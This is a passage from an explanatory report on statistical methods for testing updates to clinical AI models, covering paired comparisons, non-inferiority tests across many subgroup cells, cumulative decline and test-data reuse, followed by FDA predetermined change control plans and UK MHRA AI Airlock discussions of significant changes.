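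Pairing can also reduce the number of diagnoses that doctors have to verify. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that if two versions give the same answer for 99.5% of patients, accuracy cannot have fallen by more than half a percentage point, whatever the right answers are. When the versions disagree too often to rule out an unacceptable drop this way, reviewers check only a sample of the disagreements. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no verified answers. Another 163 audits, of updates with more disagreement, needed a median of 327 verified answers, compared with 2,906 when reviewers checked cases at random.

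The argument is much weaker for rare diseases. If one patient in 2,000 has a disease, two versions that differ on only 0.05% of patients could differ on every patient who has it. To rule out a five-point fall in sensitivity without any verified diagnoses, the team would have to show that fewer than one in 40,000 of all patients are flagged by the old version but not by the new one.

Checking only the scans on which the versions disagree would still save a lot of work. At that prevalence, 189 positive cases correspond to 378,000 scans. If the versions disagree on 1% of them, doctors have to review 3,780. They also need a reliable estimate of how many patients in the whole set have the disease.

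Balachandran's guarantee covers answers that are either right or wrong. An extension covers calibration, but nothing yet covers free text, where two versions of a report generator will nearly always produce different wording. The guarantee also assumes a stable mix of cases. When Balachandran simulated sudden shifts in that mix, the 95% intervals missed the true value in 15.9% of runs.

### Many cells at once

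If a chest X-ray product reports 14 findings, testing each one in six subgroups takes 84 tests. Testing both sensitivity and specificity, on scanners from three manufacturers, would raise the number to 504.

Many teams would look for harm by testing each cell for a statistically significant drop. If each of the 84 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will cause about four false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is about 99% if the tests are independent.

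The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it when comparing each subgroup with all other patients. The correction prevents most false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. With 283 positive cases in a cell, an uncorrected test would detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% about 83% of the time, while a test corrected for 84 cells would detect it about 36% of the time.

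Finding no significant drop is not evidence of safety, whether or not the team corrects for multiple comparisons. A comparison with fewer patients is less likely to show a significant drop even if the model got worse, so a team that tests fewer patients is likely to find less harm. MedGemma's 12-point loss on AfriMed-QA, for instance, could have been due to chance because the test had only 25 questions.

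*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of test matters. The true drop in a score is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that accepts an update unless the drop is significantly larger than the tolerance would accept this one 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test would accept it 0.08% of the time.

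They also simulated an update that improved 31 parts of a grid but lowered the score in one by 2.2 points, just beyond a tolerance of 2. With 512 cases in each part, the search for significant harm allowed release in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority test allowed it in 2.6%. The excess loss was so small that a harm test had little chance of detecting it. The harm test also did worse as the grid grew. It allowed release in 92.7% of trials when only the harmed part was tested, and correcting for 32 comparisons made an alarm even less likely.

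An update that must show non-inferiority in every cell needs no Bonferroni correction. A harmful update can be accepted only if it passes the test in a cell that it harmed, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%, however many other cells there are. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

Requiring an update to pass every test makes it more likely that a good update will be rejected. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* multiplies the power of the separate tests to get the overall power, so two tests with 80% power each give 64%. With 84 independent tests at that power, a harmless update would have less than one chance in 100 million of passing them all. To restore an overall chance of 80%, each cell needs 99.7% power, which raises the number of positive cases needed per cell in a paired comparison from 189 to about 541. The whole grid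 would then need about 45,000 positive cases, or fewer if some patients count in several cells.

A strict test can reject every proposed update. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and required that accuracy not fall by more than 3 points on any digit. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every update failed, including some that were more accurate on average than the old version. Their procedure then keeps the old version, which is safe only if that version still works well.

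The gap between patient groups can narrow after an update because one group got worse, as in the glaucoma study, so comparing the gap before and after does not avoid these problems. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) compared updated models with their frozen originals on the same patients and concluded that a claim of reduced disparity needs an explicit margin, a suitable statistical method and separate results for each group.

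### Small losses that add up

Suppose a manufacturer releases ten updates, each of which scores one point lower than the version before it. Every update is within a two-point margin, but the device ends up 10 points below the original. Chance errors accumulate too. If ten updates were each bad enough to have only a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%.

In drug trials, the gradual decline is called bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software. An update had to be no more than 5 points worse in sensitivity or specificity, and better in at least one of them. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching between the two. In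 another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. These are the average final sensitivities under four policies:

| Policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

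Comparing each update only with the last version allowed sensitivity to fall by more than 7 points. Comparing only with the original prevented that, but later updates could lose earlier gains, because a version could be much worse than the one before it and still beat the original. Only comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations. That policy also limited the expected number of bad approvals over a moving window of time.

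When the proposed updates were large improvements, the stricter policy approved them more slowly. Its average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 0.753, compared with 0.771 for the policy that checked updates only against the last version. The stricter policy also depends on a stable patient population. When the ranking of old and new versions kept changing over time, it ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, far below the 0.773 of never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

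Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to relax the assumption of a stable population. The proposed system adjusts how readily it approves updates as monitoring data come in, and it can withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty. This puts a limit on the average error if the population changes gradually and the hospital can obtain a correct diagnosis for every monitored patient. Many hospitals could not obtain all of those diagnoses.

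More recent methods set one error limit for a whole series of updates. Balachandran's method divides the permitted error among the updates. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) limits the chance of ever approving an invalid version and suggests using its method under predetermined change control plans. It defines an invalid version as one that makes too many false-positive statistical decisions, so developers would have to adapt the method to cover a loss of sensitivity.

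Test data also change over the years, which can hide a decline. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, separates changes in the model from changes in the test data. "Learning" is the new version's score minus the old version's on the new test set. "Potential" is how far the old version's score drops when it moves from the old test set to the new one. Learning minus potential gives the change in the reported score, from the old version on the old test set to the new version on the new one. If that score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and learning is zero, the whole increase comes from an easier test set.

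Their third measure, retention, is the new version's average score on all earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. At the setting they used, the original test set would carry only 0.4% of the weight after ten updates, so a separate check against it is still necessary. The method also assumes the model's task stays the same, but updates to foundation models often add tasks.

### Using the same test set again

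Collecting new cases for every update is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the old ones. They then risk keeping changes that just happen to suit those particular patients.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model on the same 100 test cases. The original model was already as good as possible. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and every test had a nominal error rate of 10%. Even so, the procedure approved at least one inferior version 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

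Because each result can influence the next proposal, a Bonferroni correction for 15 updates would have to cover all 32,767 tests the developer might have run. Feng, Pennello and colleagues propose less conservative corrections, which reuse part of the error allowance after each approval and account for the similarity between versions. The most powerful one also requires the developer to write down a retraining plan in advance. In a simulation with 15 rounds of testing on 800 cases, it led to an average of 5.5 approvals, compared with two under Bonferroni.

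Sunaryono (2026, *BRIDGE*) measured how often updates look better only because developers chose and judged them on the same data. On 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20% of the updates that raised the validation score did not improve results on data held out from the start. Across five collections of tasks, mostly non-clinical, between 38% and 64% of gains of half a point or less were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above two points.

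BRIDGE divides the validation data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, rotating the parts. It accepts the update only if the lower confidence limit of the gain exceeds a margin. It accepted no false improvements on the clinical tasks, although these came from only six sources. Sunaryono tested conventional models such as decision trees, not foundation models. Because the procedure measures overall performance, it could still accept an update that harms one cell.

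A language model that grades answers can cause the same problem if developers choose the updates it scores highest. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a separate clinical evaluation for any such update. But independent data are scarce. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies of adapted medical imaging models.

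### Ways to test less

No developer will collect data on half a million patients for each cell, so every practical way of testing has to replace some of that data with an assumption.

The most common way to test with fewer cases is to use an enriched set, in which the team gathers known positive cases from archives. In Aidoc's appendicitis test, for example, half the cases were positive. The team doesn't have to go through many negative cases to find enough positives, but this approach assumes that archived cases resemble future ones. An archive contains only cases that somebody diagnosed, so the subtlest may be missing. If doctors found some of the archived cases with the old version's help, the test will also make that version look better than it is. The share of alarms that are correct depends on prevalence, so the team has to recalculate it for ordinary patients.

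Evidence from an earlier clinical trial can sometimes be reused to test an updated model. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) considers a model that flags high-risk patients for treatment. If the old version also flagged every patient the new version flags, the earlier trial can supply the evidence. If the two groups don't overlap, the new trial can't reuse any of the earlier data. Reuse is safe only if patients and treatments have changed little since the first trial.

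A team can also borrow strength from related cells by pulling an uncertain result towards their average. Suppose the new version detects only 12 of 20 positive cases in one cell. In similar cells, average sensitivity is 90%, and true sensitivity varies between cells with a standard deviation of 3 points. A standard calculation gives the cell's own data about one-sixth of the weight and estimates its sensitivity at 85% instead of 60%. This estimate is better if the low score was due to chance, but it hides the failure if the update really broke that function. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing "without erasing rare groups" as an open problem. This problem is serious for foundation models because negative transfer can reduce performance on one condition without affecting similar ones.

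A team can also reduce testing by prioritizing cells by clinical harm. Missing a collapsed lung is usually more dangerous than missing an old rib fracture, so the team might fully test the ten cells where a miss would be most dangerous and give the others a wider margin or a quick check. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, it would need about 379 paired positive cases per cell, or 3,790 in total, instead of 45,000. Clinicians have to choose the cells and margins before anyone sees the results, and the remaining cells stay unproven.

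Developers can also choose which cells to test based on which functions are known to depend on the parts that changed. If an update leaves the whole path for CT unchanged, they only have to confirm that the model's answers on archived scans are identical, and they don't need diagnoses for those scans. If the update changes a shared decoder, every function that uses the decoder is a candidate for testing. But a list of known dependences leaves out hidden coupling, so developers can't rely on it alone.

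Running both versions on a large unlabelled archive can reveal some of the missing links. Cells where many answers change deserve a full test first. But the amount of change is an imperfect guide to harm, because some updates in Balachandran's experiments changed few answers and still lowered accuracy. Other signals are no more dependable, since Sheng and Lu found that none predicted new errors across all tasks.

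*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) applies a related idea to patient groups, ranking them for testing by how much different models disagree about them. Its five models, trained on 65,078 hospital admissions, had AUCs from 0.753 to 0.802, so some of the disagreement may be due to some models being weaker. Agreement can also mislead, because models trained on the same flawed labels may make the same mistake. A team therefore also needs to test some randomly chosen cells, including ones where neither the documentation nor the comparison of answers gives reason to expect a change.

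## How does the FDA control changes to these models?

A manufacturer that updates medical software in the United States first decides for itself whether the change needs a new FDA submission. It can skip the submission if the FDA has already authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that covers the change. The FDA recommends that these plans include tests of functions an update was not meant to change. Such tests are the right response to coupling, but the manufacturer has to identify those functions itself.

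### When a change needs a new submission

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the rules for changing a device, which depend on how it reached the market. A device cleared through the 510(k) route needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or if its intended use changes in a major way. High-risk devices go through premarket approval instead, and any change that affects their safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to that approval, with some exceptions.

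For smaller changes, the manufacturer only has to keep a record in its quality system, the set of procedures it follows to design, test and document a device. Makers of high-risk devices also list these changes in periodic reports to the FDA.

Retraining a shared trunk could affect every function, so a cautious manufacturer would file a new submission for each retraining. But a manufacturer might instead test only the function it wanted to improve, find no problem and record the update as minor. The rule works well only if the manufacturer already knows about the coupling or looks for it.

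Each device also needs its own decision. If three products share a base model, as Aidoc's might, a company that retrains the base has to consider the effect on all three.

### What a plan allows

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't resolve a problem with the plan, the FDA may authorise the device without it.

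Once the FDA authorises a plan, the company must follow it strictly. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the method that establishes the correct answer for each test case. That change alone requires a new submission. Departing from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

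The guidance on writing a plan is not binding. The FDA (2025) reissued it in August 2025 under the same title. The private consultancy The FDA Group (2025) reported in *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December 2024 text had cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order. The testing recommendations appear to be the same. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) say the reissued version has the same three parts, including a check that "non-targeted specs do not degrade".

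### Description of modifications

The first part of a plan lists the changes that the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting this list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The plan should also state how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The FDA gives hypothetical examples of what a plan can cover. These are four of them:

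| Device | Change made under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Working with more smartphones | Using images from a thermographic camera |
| Feeding tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
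| Ultrasound assistant | Better detection of abnormalities | Claiming better performance in some children |

A foundation model is attractive because a company can keep adding uses to it, but most new uses fall outside a plan. In the feeding tube example, the company retrains its model to detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one but still needs a new submission. The example includes no information on whether the retraining made the software worse at checking feeding tubes.

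A plan is better suited to retraining for existing uses. But in a model with a shared trunk, a narrowly described change, such as "retrain to improve detection of lung nodules", can alter the parameters used for every other finding. The FDA asks which parts of the software will change and why. If retraining applies to only some parts, the FDA also asks how the manufacturer will make sure it does not affect other functions.

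A company that freezes the trunk and adds an adapter can show that the old functions still give identical outputs. If it retrains the whole trunk instead, it can't point to an untouched part, so it has to rely on tests to show how the change affected those functions.

### Modification protocol

The second part of a plan explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. The FDA recommends test data that represent the intended patients and generally come from different sites than the training data. It also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about those data.

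The recommendation most relevant to coupling, in the section on performance evaluation, is that the new version should meet its targets for the planned change and still meet any other specification that "may be impacted by the modification". The FDA also recommends planning to test the entire device, where applicable, after each change and after all of them together.

How much testing this requires depends on what "may be impacted" means. A manufacturer could read it as covering only the dependences it knows about, which by definition excludes hidden coupling, or as covering every function that uses the changed parameters. The broader reading makes more sense for a shared trunk, because nobody can reliably predict which functions will get worse, but it makes testing far more expensive. The FDA does not state which reading it expects.

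The word "specifications" leaves another gap, because a manufacturer that has specified only an average score across findings has no specification to maintain for a rare one. The FDA asks which high-risk subgroups need evaluation and how the manufacturer will check that better sensitivity doesn't reduce specificity too much, but it sets no general margin or sample size. In the patient monitor example, sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of "z%" of the original device, and each manufacturer proposes its own number.

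The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. These comparisons detect different losses. The next table shows a device that detects 90% of cases at first, with a margin of 5 percentage points:

| Sensitivity over successive versions | Final version against the last one | Final version against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 94%, 88% | Down 6 points, fails | Down 2 points, passes |
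| 90%, 87%, 84% | Down 3 points, passes | Down 6 points, fails |
| 90%, 94%, 91%, 88% | Down 3 points, passes | Down 2 points, passes |

For simplicity, the table treats these sensitivities as known exactly. In the last row, the device has lost 6 points since its best version and still passes both comparisons. Comparing with every approved version would detect this loss, and it was the safest policy in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. In an appendix to the guidance, the FDA comes close to recommending this policy by asking how the manufacturer will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version".

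The baseline for comparison can also change. When a manufacturer files a new submission for a device updated under a plan, the FDA does not intend to review those updates again. The law offers some protection by requiring a new 510(k) that relies on an earlier device with a plan to compare the new device with the earlier one as it was before any planned changes. But once the FDA clears the updated version, that version can become the point of comparison for later devices, and a new plan would presumably treat it as the original.

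If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, a data file was corrupted, but if the explanation is weak, retesting gives a worse model another chance to pass by luck.

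### Impact assessment

The third part of a plan describes the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA recommends comparing the unmodified device with the device after each individual change. The manufacturer should also explain how the changes affect one another and describe their cumulative impact. The assessment should cover other software functions in the same device, but the guidance doesn't extend it to other products built on the same base model.

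The experiments by Colasurdo and colleagues show why combinations of changes matter. Training on anime destroyed the model's English only after an earlier round of training on text, so assessing each change alone would have missed the damage.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of planned changes grows. Three changes can produce seven different sets, or 15 different sequences if the order matters. Five can produce 31 sets and 325 sequences. A manufacturer can reduce the number of cases to check by fixing the order in advance and keeping the list of changes short.

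The assessment's main weakness is its timing. The manufacturer submits it with the plan, usually before training the updated model. Pilot experiments can help, but otherwise the manufacturer has to predict the effects, and gradient conflict and task similarity have both proved poor predictors of which tasks the model will perform worse on. The assessment is therefore most useful for deciding what the protocol should test.

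### Adding CT data to a chest X-ray model

Suppose a company sells software that flags ten findings on chest X-rays. One of them is pneumomediastinum, air trapped in the space between the lungs, which in this invented example appears on one X-ray in 2,000. To improve the detection of lung nodules, the company adds CT scans to the training data and retrains the shared trunk. The product itself still reads only X-rays. These are its true sensitivities before and after:

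| Finding | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 80% | 86% |
| Eight other common findings (average) | 88% | 89% |
| Pneumomediastinum | 90% | 80% |
| Average of all ten | 87.4% | 87.8% |

**Description of modifications.** If the plan mentions only retraining on more chest X-rays, it does not cover this update, which uses CT data, and the company will probably need a new submission. It is unclear whether any plan could cover the CT data, because the FDA describes retraining for better performance as using new data from "the same type and range of input signal", and a CT scan is a different type. The FDA also allows limited changes to a device's inputs, but that does not apply here because this device's inputs stay the same. The FDA's list of suitable changes is not exhaustive, so the company could propose training on CT and ask for the agency's view before filing.

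Even if the FDA agreed, the description would list the expected improvement in nodule detection but not the software's unplanned decline in finding pneumomediastinum.

**Modification protocol.** Whether the company finds the loss depends on which test it wrote into the plan:

| Test | Result for the updated model |
|---|---|
| Average sensitivity must not fall | Passes if measured accurately, because the average rises by 0.4 points |
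| At least four of the five pneumomediastinum cases expected among 10,000 unselected X-rays | Passes about 74% of the time |
| Non-inferiority test on 283 archived pneumomediastinum cases, with a 5-point margin | Almost always fails |

Comparing the updated model with both earlier versions wouldn't help with the first test, because the average hides the loss in either comparison. Even the last test could miss a loss that affects only one group, such as patients whose X-rays come from portable machines, unless the company tests enough of those patients separately.

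**Impact assessment.** The company could identify negative transfer from the CT data as a risk to all ten findings and commit to testing each one, which would lead it to the third test in the table. If it considered only the risks of better nodule detection, such as more false alarms, it would probably miss the problem. The assessment should also cover combinations of changes, because if the plan includes support for a new X-ray machine, the loss might appear only after the company has made both changes.

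The FDA might also miss the loss in a new submission, because the company could report the same average score. A reviewer could ask for separate results on pneumomediastinum in either case, but with a plan, the reviewer has to ask before the company retrains the model. The company then keeps the later test results in its own records instead of submitting them for review before release.

Radiologists might not learn of the loss from the product's labelling. The FDA recommends that the company update the labelling with a summary of current performance, but if the summary gave only the average, the software would appear to have improved.

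### Few manufacturers use these plans

Most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

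Manufacturers without a plan can still change a device by filing a new submission or, if the change is minor, recording it internally, so low use of the plans doesn't mean that the devices rarely change. But the advice to compare each update with two earlier versions, and to consider the cumulative effect of several updates, is part of the guidance on PCCPs. Most manufacturers have no authorised plan that commits them to following this advice.

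### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states on the paper's page that it is not proposing policy changes and that the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt the approaches discussed. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper was meant to "inform the development of future guidance".

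The paper may not apply to every clinical foundation model. It defines generative AI as models that produce synthetic content such as text or images, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Software that writes radiology reports would meet this definition, but software that only flags suspicious scans might not, even if developers built both from the same base model.

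The FDA is considering options for controlling changes that range from documenting a change in the manufacturer's quality system to requiring authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) fall between these options. In one of its discussion paper's 26 questions, the FDA asks which changes a manufacturer should be able to handle internally. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

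Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposed testing. Before authorisation, a manufacturer would test the device on capabilities chosen to suit its use and risk, such as recognising emergencies, calculating doses or performing consistently across patient groups. The manufacturer would test the same capabilities again after a change.

Repeating a broad set of tests after each update could reveal coupling that a manufacturer would miss if it chose tests to fit the update. Repeated testing would still not detect losses that the benchmark does not measure, just as standard tests did not detect the collapse in Colasurdo and colleagues' experiments. The FDA names three weaknesses of public benchmarks: models may have seen the questions in training, the scores may be too high to show further differences, and the cases may not represent real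 patients.

The FDA would test the finished product as hospitals use it, not the foundation model alone. In search experiments by Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, the same change of base model lowered accuracy with one prompt and raised it with another, which supports this approach.

### Changes made by another company

To write a PCCP, a manufacturer has to know what it is going to change, and a company that builds its product on someone else's model may not know. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the model's developer can change how the model formats answers or which requests it refuses, while the device manufacturer has limited access to information about the model. In Question 24 of the discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes.

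A manufacturer could write a plan that sets out in advance how to test any new version of the base model. But the manufacturer would struggle to describe the change itself as specifically as the current guidance recommends, because another company decides what to change. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate contracts that keep their products on a fixed version of the model and require notice of changes. This gives them time to test, but only while the developer keeps the old version running.

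Innolitics also suggested to the FDA in 2024 that manufacturers could repeat a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes. This would work well for large changes, but if a change affected one answer in 1,000, a test of 500 cases would have only about a 39% chance of including any affected cases. The manufacturer would also have to distinguish a real change from the normal variation between runs.

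The discussion paper proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to give the FDA more information. A model developer would submit confidential details to the agency, and device manufacturers could refer to them in their own submissions with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could include:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
- known failures in healthcare
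- benchmark results by subgroup
- safeguards and the availability of audit logs
- commitments to notify manufacturers of updates.

The notification commitments would probably help most with coupling, because a manufacturer that knows about an update can test for its effects. The files could also help the FDA identify devices that share a base model, at least when their manufacturers refer to the same file. Hospitals might not see that information.

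Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. This is sensible because a base model's test results may not hold after fine-tuning. The larger obstacle is getting developers to participate, since the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Question 25 asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

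It is also unclear how the FDA would treat a model that hospitals fine-tune themselves. In a citizen petition summarised by The FDA Group, Mosaic Clinical Technologies asks whether a model that interprets both images and text, and is sold for hospitals to fine-tune on their own data, is a finished device that needs authorisation or only a component of one. The answer could affect who has to test the model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on local chest X-rays could make it worse at other tasks, and the original developer might never see the results.

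## How do the UK and the EU control changes?

In Great Britain and the EU, independent organisations assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class. They are called Approved Bodies in Britain and notified bodies in the EU. A manufacturer has to go back to them when it makes a large enough change. (Northern Ireland follows EU device law.)

Neither the UK nor the EU yet has a working legal equivalent of the American predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The British government has drafted rules for one. The EU's AI Act contains a similar provision, but that provision will not affect medical devices until August 2028. Both systems let manufacturers decide how to check whether an update has worsened functions it was not meant to change.

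### Britain's draft test for a significant change

Great Britain regulates devices under rules from 2002 that derive from older EU directives. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but the guidance on what counts as substantial is old. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme that tries out the rules on real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the current framework as "fragmented, dated, and challenging to interpret consistently". Many manufacturers turn to newer EU guidance, although it interprets a different law. Approved Bodies settle many questions case by case.

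On 11 February 2026, the Airlock brought together regulators, clinicians, researchers and companies to try out a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records what they concluded and is not MHRA policy. The flowchart has three stages:

| Stage | Probably significant, according to delegates | Possibly minor, or unsettled |
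|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Use in children instead of adults, or by lay people instead of professionals | New patient groups when the stated purpose covers "all patients" |
| Product and model | New data to support a new population; less human oversight | More training data from a population already validated |
| Impact | Anything that raises the device's risk class | Bug fixes, security updates and the sum of many small changes |

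Delegates worried that a broadly worded intended purpose could hide real changes in function. A language model can also go beyond its intended purpose even if the wording stays the same. TORTUS, a tool that turns consultations into clinical notes, produced content outside its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and in 20% with them.

At the product stage, delegates wanted manufacturers to look at patient groups and downstream effects as well as overall performance. They also wanted interface changes taken seriously, because even a shifted decimal point can be dangerous. At the impact stage, many cared less about how a change was labelled than about the response to it, which could be a full reassessment, a targeted review or something lighter.

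The hypothetical chest X-ray product from the FDA discussion shows where the flowchart could fail. Retraining it with CT scans slightly raises average sensitivity and leaves the intended purpose and risk class unchanged. The update looks minor at every stage unless the manufacturer has tested pneumomediastinum separately and found the drop in sensitivity. Using the flowchart to decide how much to test is therefore circular, because its answer depends on test results the manufacturer doesn't have yet.

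Delegates proposed that a PCCP should exclude any change that the manufacturer can't adequately monitor. Rare findings are hard to monitor. A hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year would see about five cases of a finding that appears on one in 2,000. Read strictly, the proposal would keep most retraining of a shared trunk out of a PCCP, but nobody has defined adequate monitoring.

### Changing one layer of a language-model system

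NHS Safe Summarisation uses a language model to summarise patients' electronic records for clinicians, who can edit the result. Delegates divided systems like this into four layers: the foundation model, the rules that control how the system uses it, the information it receives and the settings it runs with. They concluded that a change to one layer may affect how the others work, so the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its significance. The search experiments by Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab support this, because the effect of a new base model depended on the prompt.

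Small changes to prompts seemed manageable within a PCCP, as long as the manufacturer documents them and performance stays within limits set in advance. Adding trusted documents to the model's input would probably still need a structured evaluation. Delegates thought switching to a different version of the foundation model would usually fall outside a PCCP.

The product's own plan was more permissive. According to the MHRA, it covered changes to the foundation model, prompts, reference data and monitoring, each with its own triggers, evidence requirements and human sign-off. A change of foundation model could count as major or minor, depending on whether the new model belonged to the same family and whether its reasoning architecture differed.

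MedGemma 1.5 scored lower than its predecessor on some of the old tests, so coming from the same model family is weak evidence that an update is safe. A manufacturer that classified such an update as minor for that reason could easily miss the losses. The delegates' more cautious position fits the evidence better, though it would mean more reassessments for products whose suppliers release new models every few months.

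Under the plan, the team continuously monitors the tool on measures such as invented content and completeness, and uses the same measures to decide whether a planned change can go ahead. If a result misses its threshold, the change stops. This is a useful safeguard because it gives a manufacturer less freedom to choose tests that suit the update. However, somebody still has to decide which measures are relevant to each change, and an overall score can hide a decline in one area.

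Random variation in the answers makes testing harder. Suppose the old version leaves a drug allergy out of one patient's summary in one run out of 20, and the new version does so in one run out of five. If testers run each version once, they have only a 19% chance of seeing the old one include the allergy and the new one omit it, so they need repeated runs. A second language model can grade the results, but the Airlock found that this was not enough on its own, and delegates warned that the grader may have the same blind spots as the system it grades.

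Delegates also wanted a PCCP to set out when a manufacturer would return to an earlier version. Two versions of each of the four layers make 16 possible combinations, and restoring the old foundation model while keeping the new prompts may produce one that nobody has tested. A safe rollback restores all four layers to versions that the manufacturer tested together.

### Helping one patient group without harming another

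DeepX's Dermosight helps pharmacies decide which patients with suspicious skin lesions need further assessment for cancer. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the software could work less well for patients with darker skin even if its overall score is good. DeepX asked whether a PCCP could authorise retraining in advance in case monitoring revealed such a gap.

Delegates supported the idea in principle, provided performance stayed within agreed limits and the intended purpose did not change. But retraining changes the model for everyone. At the workshop, delegates also discussed how to avoid improving results for one group while worsening them for another, which is the problem of negative transfer between patient groups. The Airlock did not settle on a method.

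Testing each skin type separately would require many cancer cases. Suppose DeepX runs both versions on the same images and they disagree on 6% of cancers. To rule out a 5-point fall in sensitivity, it would need about 189 cancers in each group. If it used the six skin types that dermatologists commonly distinguish, it would need more than 1,100 cancers, spread evenly across all six. The company could find enough cases for lighter skin, but it might not find enough in Britain for the darkest skin types. Reliable training for every group could take ten times as much data as the country has.

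Images from other countries or synthetic images could fill the gap, but it is unclear whether regulators would accept either. Delegates warned that synthetic images may amplify existing bias. Training on them seems less risky than testing on them, because a test on real patients could still expose a training mistake.

DeepX also raised a change that would leave the model untouched. If clinicians gradually stopped confirming its results, the same errors would reach more patients. Comparing the old and new software on archived images would show no difference, but MHRA notes that such a change could alter the device's risk profile and even its classification.

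### Small changes that add up

Delegates strongly agreed that manufacturers need to track cumulative change. They wanted a PCCP to define how a manufacturer measures the combined effect of a series of updates and when that effect requires reassessment. They did not choose a reference point for measuring it, although the choice matters. Simulations by Feng and colleagues supported comparing each update with every approved version.

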